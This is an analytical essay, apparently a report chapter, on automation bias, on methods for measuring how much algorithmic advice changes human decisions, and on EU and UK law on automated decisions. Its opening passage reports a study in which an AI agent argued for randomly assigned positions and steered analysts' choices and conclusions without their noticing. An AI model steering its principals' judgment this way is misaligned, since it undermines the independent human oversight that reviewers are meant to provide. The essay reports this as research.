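The work involved four choices, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

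The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time, because the coin would have matched their own preference half the time. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent argued for it than if it argued for the alternative.

The effect on the final recommendation is less clear. The agent was also randomly assigned a preference for expanding or ending the programme. This shifted recommendations by 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent's preferences on the four earlier choices may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst who rejects the agent's conclusion can still end up with it by accepting how the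 agent set up the problem.

When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts may have been sincere, since someone who finds an argument convincing may come to regard it as their own, and they remembered most of their decisions accurately.

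Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a similar problem in pilots' memories. When pilots described their decisions after simulated flights, they often "remembered" cues they had expected but that had never appeared. Such results are a reason to give little weight to interviews in which reviewers say a system didn't influence them, including those with the Home Office's asylum decision-makers.

The Anthropic study has several limits. It was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The agent argued for a side, unlike a tool that only displays a score. Both options were also defensible, so following the agent was not an error and, strictly speaking, not automation bias.

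The agent improved the work in other respects. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Employers would have good reason to want the agent, but if many teams use the same one, its preferences could lead them to similar conclusions, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

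### When reviewers follow the output too little

Evidence for a general bias towards machines is weaker than these experiments might suggest. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no tendency among ordinary citizens or civil servants to follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert.

In one experiment, citizens showed *selective adherence*: they were more likely to accept a negative prediction about someone if it matched a stereotype about that person's group. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants studied did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that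 this had made them more alert.

Selective adherence is a serious problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to correct a biased system. If a reviewer rejects a fifth of the system's output and those rejections mostly benefit people from the reviewer's own group, the review adds another bias to the system's, even though the rejection rate may make the reviewer look independent.

Reviewers can also make a good system's results worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. In the 5,264 readings with AI, the displayed prediction was wrong 120 times (2.3%), while the pathologists' final diagnosis was wrong 460 times (8.7%). The 4,804 correct diagnoses included 477 that the pathologists had got wrong without the AI.

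That leaves 460 wrong diagnoses, and the AI's mistakes can account for at most 120 of them. In at least 340 readings, the pathologists reached a wrong diagnosis with the correct one on the screen. They were right 91% of the time, but accepting every prediction would have made them right almost 98% of the time. The AI helped them a great deal, and they would have gained more by following it more often. But this is easy to see only once the correct diagnoses are known, and the same reluctance to follow the AI would protect patients if it performed worse at another hospital.

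In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a system improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden outputs were wrong. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. One reviewer overrides 200 outputs, which corrects 60 of the system's 100 errors but also reverses 140 correct outputs. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, even though the reviewer caught most of the errors. A colleague who overrides only 50 outputs, 40 of them wrong, raises accuracy to 93%. A manager who rewarded a high override rate to encourage independence would favor the reviewer who lowered accuracy.

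### Which remedies work

Showing reviewers an explanation of a system's reasoning has not reliably helped them spot its flaws. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to do so. *AI Consilium* describes two medical studies with similar results. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

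Even explaining a system's weaknesses can increase people's trust in it. In a 2002 experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Participants who also learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more, perhaps because an error with a known cause seems like an exception. These findings are a problem for the FDA's fourth criterion, which is based on the idea that an explanation professionals can review will keep them from relying mainly on the software's advice.

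Reviewers who judge a case before they see the output have their own view to compare with it, but they may still abandon that view. Many players in the cooperation game followed the AI even though they had already assessed their partner. In the Anthropic study, analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. The best reason for judging first may be that it leaves a record of when the output changed someone's mind and whether the change was for the better.

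Warnings alone seem to do little. The students in the 1999 experiment knew that their aid could be wrong and their gauges could not, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias works better, but in a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, it reduced only commission errors, not omission errors. This is probably because trained people can learn to check every message, but have nothing to check when no message appears.

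In the same experiment, two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. This is a problem for organisations that rely on a second signature. A second reviewer who sees the same output before judging the case is open to the same bias, and may also assume that the first reviewer has checked it.

Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which Skitka and her colleagues made people answerable for different parts of a task. Those answerable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds than those answerable only for how well they tracked a target, or for nothing. If this carries over to offices, making staff answerable for correct decisions might reduce the bias, but making them answerable for how many cases they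 close won't.

Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who felt personally accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are the ones who feel accountable. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) offered some participants a bonus for good performance and found no consistent effect.

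Their experiment also produced one of the clearest cases of a remedy for automation bias backfiring. They asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants accepted more of the wrong figures, presumably because accepting them was less work. Supplying a correction took only a few seconds of typing, a much smaller burden than the penalties some real reviewers face, but it was enough to change what people did.

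Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding effort at a different point in the review. *Reflection machines* would ask reviewers questions that make them think about their reasons, and *defeaters* would warn them that an output may be unreliable and require them to look at other evidence. Both ideas are plausible for decisions without severe time pressure. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that reviewers should face the questions before accepting an output as well as before rejecting one, or they will learn to avoid the questions by agreeing. Reviewers who get used to defeaters may also treat every case without a warning as safe, which would be another omission error.

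### The same output with different reviewers

The same output can be closer to the decision with one reviewer than with another, because people differ in how much weight they give it. The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues gives a rough measure of this reliance, on a scale from 0, where an expert ignores the AI, to 1, where the expert adopts its prediction completely. When the final estimate falls between the expert's first figure and the AI's, the score is the share of that distance the expert moved.

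In the statistical model, an expert with less than five years' experience and the lowest confidence has a reliance of 0.51. Each step up in experience (to 5–10 years, 10–15 years and more than 15 years) lowers reliance by 0.06, so an expert with the same confidence and more than 15 years' experience has a reliance of 0.33.

Suppose both experts would estimate 16% tumour cells on their own, and the AI predicts 36%. The less experienced expert moves to about 26% and the more experienced one to about 23%. The laboratory's minimum is 25%, so the prediction changes the result only for the less experienced expert. The numbers are only illustrative, since just two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience and other differences between the experts may explain part of the gap.

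The interface also affects reliance. The countdown raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, a small change but enough to decide a borderline case. Jovchevski and colleagues report that reviews of earlier research found more automation bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis, and when it doesn't show its confidence in each case. A hospital could therefore move a program closer to the diagnosis by replacing a probability with the words "send for testing", without changing the model.

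A reviewer's attitude to AI may matter more than their job title. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, and sceptics caught more errors. Sceptics would be less useful with a system like the one in the lung trial, where pathologists already rejected too many correct predictions.

An organisation also cannot count on seniority to prevent automation bias. Experience reduced reliance among the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study. In a study of mammograms, wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level less accurate, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. Among pilots, however, the more experienced were more prone to omission errors. To find out how close a system is to its decisions, a deployer has to test the system with its own reviewers, on the screens they use, and include cases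 in which the output is wrong or missing.

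## Measuring how much a system changes decisions

A system's influence is the difference its output makes to outcomes when everything else stays the same, including the reviewers, the evidence in the file and the mix of cases. A single case can't show this difference, because a reviewer who has seen the output can't then decide as if they hadn't. Researchers therefore compare groups of cases that are alike except that reviewers saw the output in only one group.

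The override rate is much easier to obtain because software can log it automatically. But it describes only cases in which reviewers saw the output, and the comparison also requires cases in which they didn't.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose reviewers in two offices approve or refuse applications, and a system recommends a decision on each one. In both offices, the reviewers agree with the recommendation in 96% of cases. Each office then hides the recommendation from reviewers in a random half of its cases, but the system still records it.

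| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when reviewers see the output | 96% | 96% |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Agreement when the output is hidden | 90% | 60% |
| Net shift towards the output | 6 points | 36 points |

Office A's reviewers mostly reach the system's conclusions on their own, while in Office B the recommendation changes the result in more than a third of cases. An inspector who saw only the override rates would treat the two offices alike.

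The net shift can hide changes in opposite directions. Some reviewers may reject a conclusion they would otherwise have reached, because they distrust the system or because its output prompts them to reread the file. In office A, reviewers working alone would disagree with the system in 10 cases out of 100. If seeing the output leads them to agree in six of those cases and has no other effect, it changes six decisions. But it could also lead them to agree in all ten and disagree in four cases where they would otherwise have agreed, which would change 14 decisions with the same net shift of 6 points. In office B, the number of changed decisions is between 36 and 44 out of 100.

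Low influence doesn't prove that anyone is exercising judgement, either. Office A's reviewers might have stopped opening files and be clicking "accept" on nearly everything. The system would then be very close to the decision, but its influence would still be small because careful reviewers would have reached the same result in 90% of cases. In the remaining cases, people would be harmed by mistakes that a careful reviewer would have caught. An assessor therefore has to look at both proximity and influence.

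### How far advice moves an estimate

When the output is a number, researchers often use a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an officer puts a suspect's risk of reoffending at 40%, then sees a score of 80% and settles on 70%. The officer has moved 30 of the 40 points between the first estimate and the score, so the weight of advice is 0.75. If the officer moves away from the score, the weight is negative. The pathologists' reliance scores in Rosbach and colleagues' study work in the same way.

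The measure works poorly when the first estimate is already close to the advice. An officer who starts at 78%, sees 80% and moves to 79% gets a weight of 0.5 for a change that hardly matters. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Leaving such cases out would hide any in which the advice confirmed the officer's own mistake.

An average can also mislead. A mean weight of 0.5 may describe an office where everyone moves halfway towards the system's score, or one where half the staff adopt every score and the rest ignore them all. In the second office, a suspect's result depends heavily on who gets the file.

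The weight of advice also measures movement in an estimate, whether or not it changes the outcome. If the "high risk" category starts at 50%, the officer who moves from 40% to 70% moves the suspect into that category. A colleague who starts at 60%, sees the same 80% and ends at 75% has the same weight of advice, but had already placed the suspect in that category.

### An entropy measure of human responsibility

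Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, took a different approach, using autonomous weapons as their main example. They wanted to calculate how much of a joint result comes from the human. Their measure relies on entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. In its simple form, the measure is:

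Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action and Y is the system's output. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the output. The human's responsibility ranges from 1, when the output reveals nothing about the action, to 0, when the output determines it completely.

Suppose the systems in both offices recommend approval half the time, and reviewers follow each kind of recommendation in 96% of cases. Reviewers then approve half of all applications, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known is −0.96 log₂ 0.96 − 0.04 log₂ 0.04, or about 0.24 bits. Human responsibility is therefore about 0.24, six times the 4% override rate. It is higher because rare overrides are hard to predict, and each one carries a lot of information.

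But the result is 0.24 in both offices, although the net number of decisions the recommendation changes is six times as high in office B. If office A's reviewers still approve half the applications when the output is hidden, their 90% agreement with it gives a human responsibility of 0.47. Taken literally, this means that more than half of the outcome came from a system whose output nobody saw. The formula counts everything the output and the decision have in common, including agreement that arises because both rest on the same facts.

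Douer and Meyer call their quantity the human's *unique* contribution, so a conclusion that the reviewer and the system reach separately does not count towards it. The definition is coherent, but their model assumes a rational human, and without that assumption it gives strange results. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin scores 1, and one who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores 0.

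The measure is more useful to designers, who can use estimates of how well the human and the machine each tell a target from a harmless object to work out beforehand how much the human is likely to add. Douer and Meyer found that the human's contribution is often low even when people keep major functions, and they conclude that general policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading. They also advise caution with systems whose behaviour changes over time, because the mathematics assumes that behaviour stays the same.

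### Experiments that separate influence from agreement

The most direct experiment is the one in the two offices, which randomizes whether the reviewer sees the software's output. The software must still run when its output is hidden. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes this arrangement as "silently deployed". Without a record of the hidden outputs, nobody can calculate how often reviewers would have agreed with them anyway.

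A trial needs more cases to detect a smaller effect. For an 80% chance of detecting office A's 6-point shift, it needs about 280 cases in each group, whereas about 20 would be enough for office B's shift. The organisation also has to run two procedures side by side throughout the trial.

Withholding an output is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps, because a trial denies one group a benefit if the output helps and exposes the other group to harm if it doesn't. A hospital couldn't reasonably switch off a sepsis alarm that it knows saves lives, but it could vary something smaller, such as whether the alarm also recommends a treatment. Rules can also restrict trials. Dutch probation officers had to run OxRec in every case, so a trial would have needed an exemption. The pause in February 2026 allowed a rough before-and-after comparison, but the service introduced other safeguards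 at the same time.

A second method is to ask reviewers for a judgement before they see the output and again afterwards. Each case then has its own comparison, and nobody goes without the output. The extra time this takes is a serious objection in an emergency department but a minor one in a planning office. The method also changes the process, because reviewers may defend a view they have written down, or may not think very hard the first time if they know a score is coming. The experiment also needs a group that judges twice without any output, which the pathology study lacked.

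Planting errors measures only how reviewers respond when the output is wrong. The organisation inserts false outputs into some cases and counts how many reviewers accept them. It also needs to know how often people make the same mistakes without the system. If 30% of reviewers accept a planted error and 10% would have made that mistake anyway, the output accounts for the other 20 percentage points. The errors have to be realistic, so people who know the work well need to write them.

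Planting errors in live cases is hard to justify when a decision affects someone's liberty or health, even if a supervisor plans to intercept the result, because the supervisor may miss it. Closed files and invented cases are safer, though reviewers may behave differently if they recognise a test. Staff should also learn about the test afterwards, which may make them more suspicious of correct outputs for a while.

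Accidents sometimes provide the same information without anyone having to deceive a reviewer, as the software fault in Allegheny County did. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes another accident, which Bushway, Owens and Piehl used to study American sentencing guidelines. Officials had miscalculated some recommended sentences, and the recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences judges passed.

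### A randomised trial in Dane County

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide soon after an arrest whether the arrested person may go free on a signed promise to return, known locally as a signature bond, or must deposit cash. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. It uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. A separate formula uses the scores to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

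Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they describe as the first randomised trial of pretrial risk scores in real criminal cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court employees calculated Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores for everyone. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. If it ended in an odd digit, the judge decided without the printout. Clerks issued the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew the next one, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

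Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up planned for each case. The published analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge granted signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout and 705 of the 948 with it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards.

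That total conceals some movement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the recommendation, including the recommendations the judge never saw. Their counts give the following rates of cash bail:

| The formula recommended | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
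| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

The judge became more lenient where the formula recommended leniency and stricter where it recommended cash bail, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. If the groups were otherwise alike, roughly 28 people had to find cash for bail because of the printout and about 21 avoided it. The smaller of these two changes could be due to chance.

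Agreement with the recommendation was 69.9% when the judge couldn't see it and 75.5% when the judge could, a shift of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. So most of the agreement would have occurred without the printout. The share of decisions the printout changed, in either direction, is much less certain and, by the same arithmetic as for the two offices, could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. The upper end is implausible, since the printout would have had to reverse every disagreement that would have occurred without it and create almost as many new ones, but the counts alone don't rule it out.

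The printout may also have affected women and men differently. Women received signature bonds in 84% of cases with the printout and 79% without it, while men received them in 72% with it and 74% without it. Imai and colleagues treat such differences as only suggestive, which seems right given that the data include about 400 women.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout didn't change how often the judge misjudged cases. Following the formula in every case would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it, because more people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway would have had to post cash bail. The judge's limited reliance on the tool therefore looks sensible. The judge also had other information, including a sworn police account of the arrest and sometimes details of the person's job and family.

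One county's results may not hold elsewhere, and the trial can't separate the effects of the several things the printout combined. *Triage Score* (2026) evaluates the same tool with a randomised trial in Utah. The researchers there could see all the information the judges had, some of which was missing in Dane County.

### Scores and recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges were already receiving risk levels when House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. The law added a recommendation to release people with low or moderate risk without requiring money bail. Judges could override it by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk". They made most of these decisions in a few minutes over the phone, after a court officer had described the case.

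Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied the reform in 2018 by following the state's figures over time. Judges changed how they set bail at first, but gradually returned to their old habits. If they had followed every recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Some judges followed the recommendations most of the time and others rarely did, so the state average describes few of them well.

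A comparison over time can't rule out other causes. The legislature acted because the number of people behind bars had grown sharply, and the same pressure might have made judges more lenient even without a recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, therefore used high-risk defendants as a comparison group, since the law recommended nothing for them.

Albright's study also separates the effects of scores and recommendations, which the Dane County printout combined. Between March 2011 and June 2013, Kentucky calculated risk levels the same way and changed only the recommendations. If judges used recommendations purely as information about risk, the new ones should have made no difference, because they added no information about risk beyond the risk level.

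Before the change, judges set bail without money for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The recommendation raised this share by 15 percentage points, according to the 2024 version of the study, which covered about 131,000 cases.

Albright then compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. A score of 13 on the risk checklist counted as moderate and led to a recommendation, while a score of 14 counted as high and did not. After the law took effect, crossing that line lowered the rate of bail without money by 13.7 percentage points. The gap had already been 6.1 percentage points before the law, partly because a "high" label made judges stricter. The difference, 7.6 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the recommendation alone.

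The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may have ignored until then. Albright estimated that judges had already considered them in about 81% of cases, and adjusting for this reduces the effect to 6.2 points. The later version, Albright (2025), puts the increase for defendants near the cut-off at 30–40%, down from about 50% in the earlier version.

Albright argues that the recommendation changed judges' decisions because it protected them. If someone commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature, while one who ignored it has to take the blame alone. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if judges respected the legislature's wishes, or found it slightly easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Under any of these explanations, the words "release without money" affected decisions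 in a way that the words "moderate risk" had not.

The legislature's choice of cut-off mattered too. About 90% of cases scored below 14, the cut-off for recommending bail without money, but judges had been setting such bail in only 32% of cases. Matching existing practice would have required a cut-off of 4. Much of the algorithm's apparent influence therefore came from lawmakers who wanted more people released.

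The recommendation was the same for everyone with a given score, but it widened a racial gap. Black defendants benefited less from it than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded to it less.

A 15-point change in bail and a 4-point change in release can both be right, because the figures come from different methods and measure different steps in the decision chain. Some people pay money bail and go home, so no longer requiring it saves them money but doesn't change whether they are released. The recommendation would therefore seem very influential to an assessor who looked only at the judge's decision, but would seem to have little effect to one who counted people in jail.

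Systems that advise on decisions about people's liberty can change fewer of those decisions than either their supporters or critics expect. A system that changes almost no decisions can't improve many of them, which is a problem for a supplier that promises better decisions while assuring regulators that its product is only advisory.

### Influence after months of use

A reviewer may treat a system differently after six months than in the first week. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility. They distinguish the *immediate effect* of seeing a system's output for the first time from the *habituation effect*, the further change that comes with repeated use. Together these make up the *global effect*, the difference between always having the output and never having had it.

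Suppose reviewers would agree with a system in 60% of cases if they never saw its output. They agree in 70% when they first see it, and in 90% after using it in every case for months. The system's lasting influence is 30 percentage points, but a trial that ends after a few days will measure only about 10.

A longer trial doesn't fully solve the problem if reviewers are shown the output in a random half of cases. They then get less used to it than they would in normal operation. If reliance grows in proportion to exposure, they will agree in about 80% of the cases where they see the output, and the measured influence will be 20 percentage points instead of 30.

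A short trial can also exaggerate a system's lasting influence, because reviewers who keep getting false alarms may learn to ignore it. Kentucky's reform would have looked far more successful if researchers had measured only the first few months.

The Dane County trial is open to this objection because it assigned the printout case by case. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that seeing the printout in one case affected later decisions and found none, but their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) uses the same data to simulate judges with various biases. The trial's design and the judges' habits could together distort the estimated effect.

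To measure a system's immediate effect separately from habituation, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped "double wedge" design, which assigns reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always see the system's output and some never do. Others start seeing it at different dates, and a further group has it from the beginning and loses it at different dates. Comparing new users with reviewers who have never had the system gives the immediate effect, and comparing long-standing users with new ones gives habituation.

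This design needs many reviewers. In one set of simulations, in which people relied on the system more and more, the design needed about 175 reviewers to become more accurate than case-by-case assignment. It needed more than 800 when the tendency to increase reliance was half as strong, and almost 3,700 when it was a quarter as strong. A smaller organisation could assign each reviewer to always or never see the output for several months. That measures the global effect more efficiently, but doesn't show how it built up. Because colleagues talk to each other, it may also be necessary to assign whole offices rather than individuals.

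Taking the output away from reviewers after long use measures what Wang and Baiocchi call the *skilling effect*, the change in their ability to decide without the system. If they now decide worse than colleagues who never had it, they have lost some of that ability. Hiding the output in an office that has used it for five years shows how current staff manage without it, which may be quite different from how the office worked before. An organisation can record that earlier baseline by running the software for a few months before anyone sees its output.

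## Legal tests that ask whether a person really decided

Regulators rarely have measurements of influence like those from Dane County and Kentucky. Some laws don't require them, because their special rules apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. These laws cover a system that acts alone, even if every reviewer would have reached the same result, but not one that heavily sways a careful reviewer. Colorado's statute and the EU's AI Act have broader thresholds and also cover some systems that merely affect a decision.

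### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

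An organisation may still automate such a decision completely if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

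Europe's data protection authorities interpret Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, to include decisions that a person only formally approves. Under their guidelines, revised in February 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rules by fabricating human involvement. A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

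Guidelines don't bind courts, but a Dutch court used similar criteria in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the court found for three of the four that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome. Placing the burden of proof on Uber mattered a great deal, since only the company had the records of what its reviewers did.

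### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to do things such as repay a loan, and sends the scores to banks and other customers. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

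The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The answer came in December 2023, in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 has three conditions, and the judges found that all of them were met:

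1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include "a measure". The judges concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed this, because SCHUFA's scoring is a form of profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated.
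3. *It must have legal or similarly significant effects.* The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

So producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The first step is the important one because it treats SCHUFA, not the bank, as making the decision. The scoring is still automated even if a bank employee looks at the application afterwards. The bank's reliance on the score matters only for the third condition, as evidence of how much the score affects the applicant.

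Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, found it less clear that a score is a decision at all. In ordinary language it isn't, since a number doesn't settle whether anyone gets a loan. The judges' better argument was that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" could have left OQ with no way to get an explanation of it. She could not have demanded one from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. Even if the bank's refusal was an automated decision and she had a right to information from the bank, the bank generally could not have explained the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

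The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided such an exception. The Wiesbaden court already had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

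The judgment sets no threshold for how much reliance is enough. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, 200 of them with a low score. It refuses 196 of those 200, and it also refuses 240 of the other 800 for reasons such as unstable income. An applicant with a low score therefore has a 98% chance of refusal, which is the figure closest to the one in the judgment. The bank's decisions still depart from the score in 24% of all cases, which can make the bank look independent of the score.

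Even 98% agreement doesn't show how often the scores changed the bank's decision. If the bank would have refused 150 of the 200 without seeing any score, the scores caused the other 46 refusals. The judges didn't require this kind of comparison. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that the score normally determines whether and how a lender will offer a contract.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* says the ruling covers scores that bank staff follow for almost all credit decisions, even though the staff take part in the process. That reading fits the judgment if the scoring itself counts as the automated decision. The judges left open whether the bank's refusal was also an automated decision.

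A supplier's duties therefore depend on how its customers use its output. If SCHUFA sends the same score to a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off and to another that treats it as one factor among many, producing the score could be an automated decision in the first case but not in the second. A supplier can't tell which case applies without asking its customers, and a supplier that wants to avoid these duties has a reason not to ask.

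### A proposed amendment to Article 22

Article 22 itself has not changed, but the EU is negotiating an amendment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The proposal's most practical change concerns the contract exception. At present, the fact that a person could make the decision equally well can count against a company's claim that full automation was necessary. Under the proposal, that fact alone would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. Turki reports that a study for the European Trade Union Institute concluded this would have strengthened Uber's position against its drivers, because Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was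 necessary for its contract with them.

The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, were more cautious about the wording. Their first draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But the explanatory text in a later draft from May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still deals with the contract exception and states that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could also take it.

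EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can start once the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In June, two parliamentary committees published a joint draft that largely kept an earlier committee draft's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

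The Commission's package would also give employers more grounds to refuse a request for personal data, for instance if a worker wants the data as evidence in an employment dispute. Other Uber drivers had used such requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work. This change could matter just as much for anyone who suspects that no person reviewed their case, because it is hard to show that without the employer's records.

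### The British rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since rewritten this part of it. On 5 February 2026 four new articles replaced Article 22:

- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.
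- Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data.
- Article 22C requires safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the articles don't apply retroactively. A parallel set of rules for police forces covers only decisions with an adverse effect.

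The ICO, as quoted by the data protection law blog Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British company no longer needs a special exception to let software refuse an ordinary customer, so it has less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed the case. A company that admits to automation gives people a more accurate picture than one that has an employee approve the software's decisions without reviewing them.

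The drawback is that much of the protection now comes after the decision and depends on the person complaining. Cigna expected few patients to appeal against its batch denials, and British applicants may be no more likely to complain. Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO also wrongly believed that their tools only supported decisions. Employers who believe this have no reason to offer the safeguards, so a rejected applicant may never learn that they could contest the decision.

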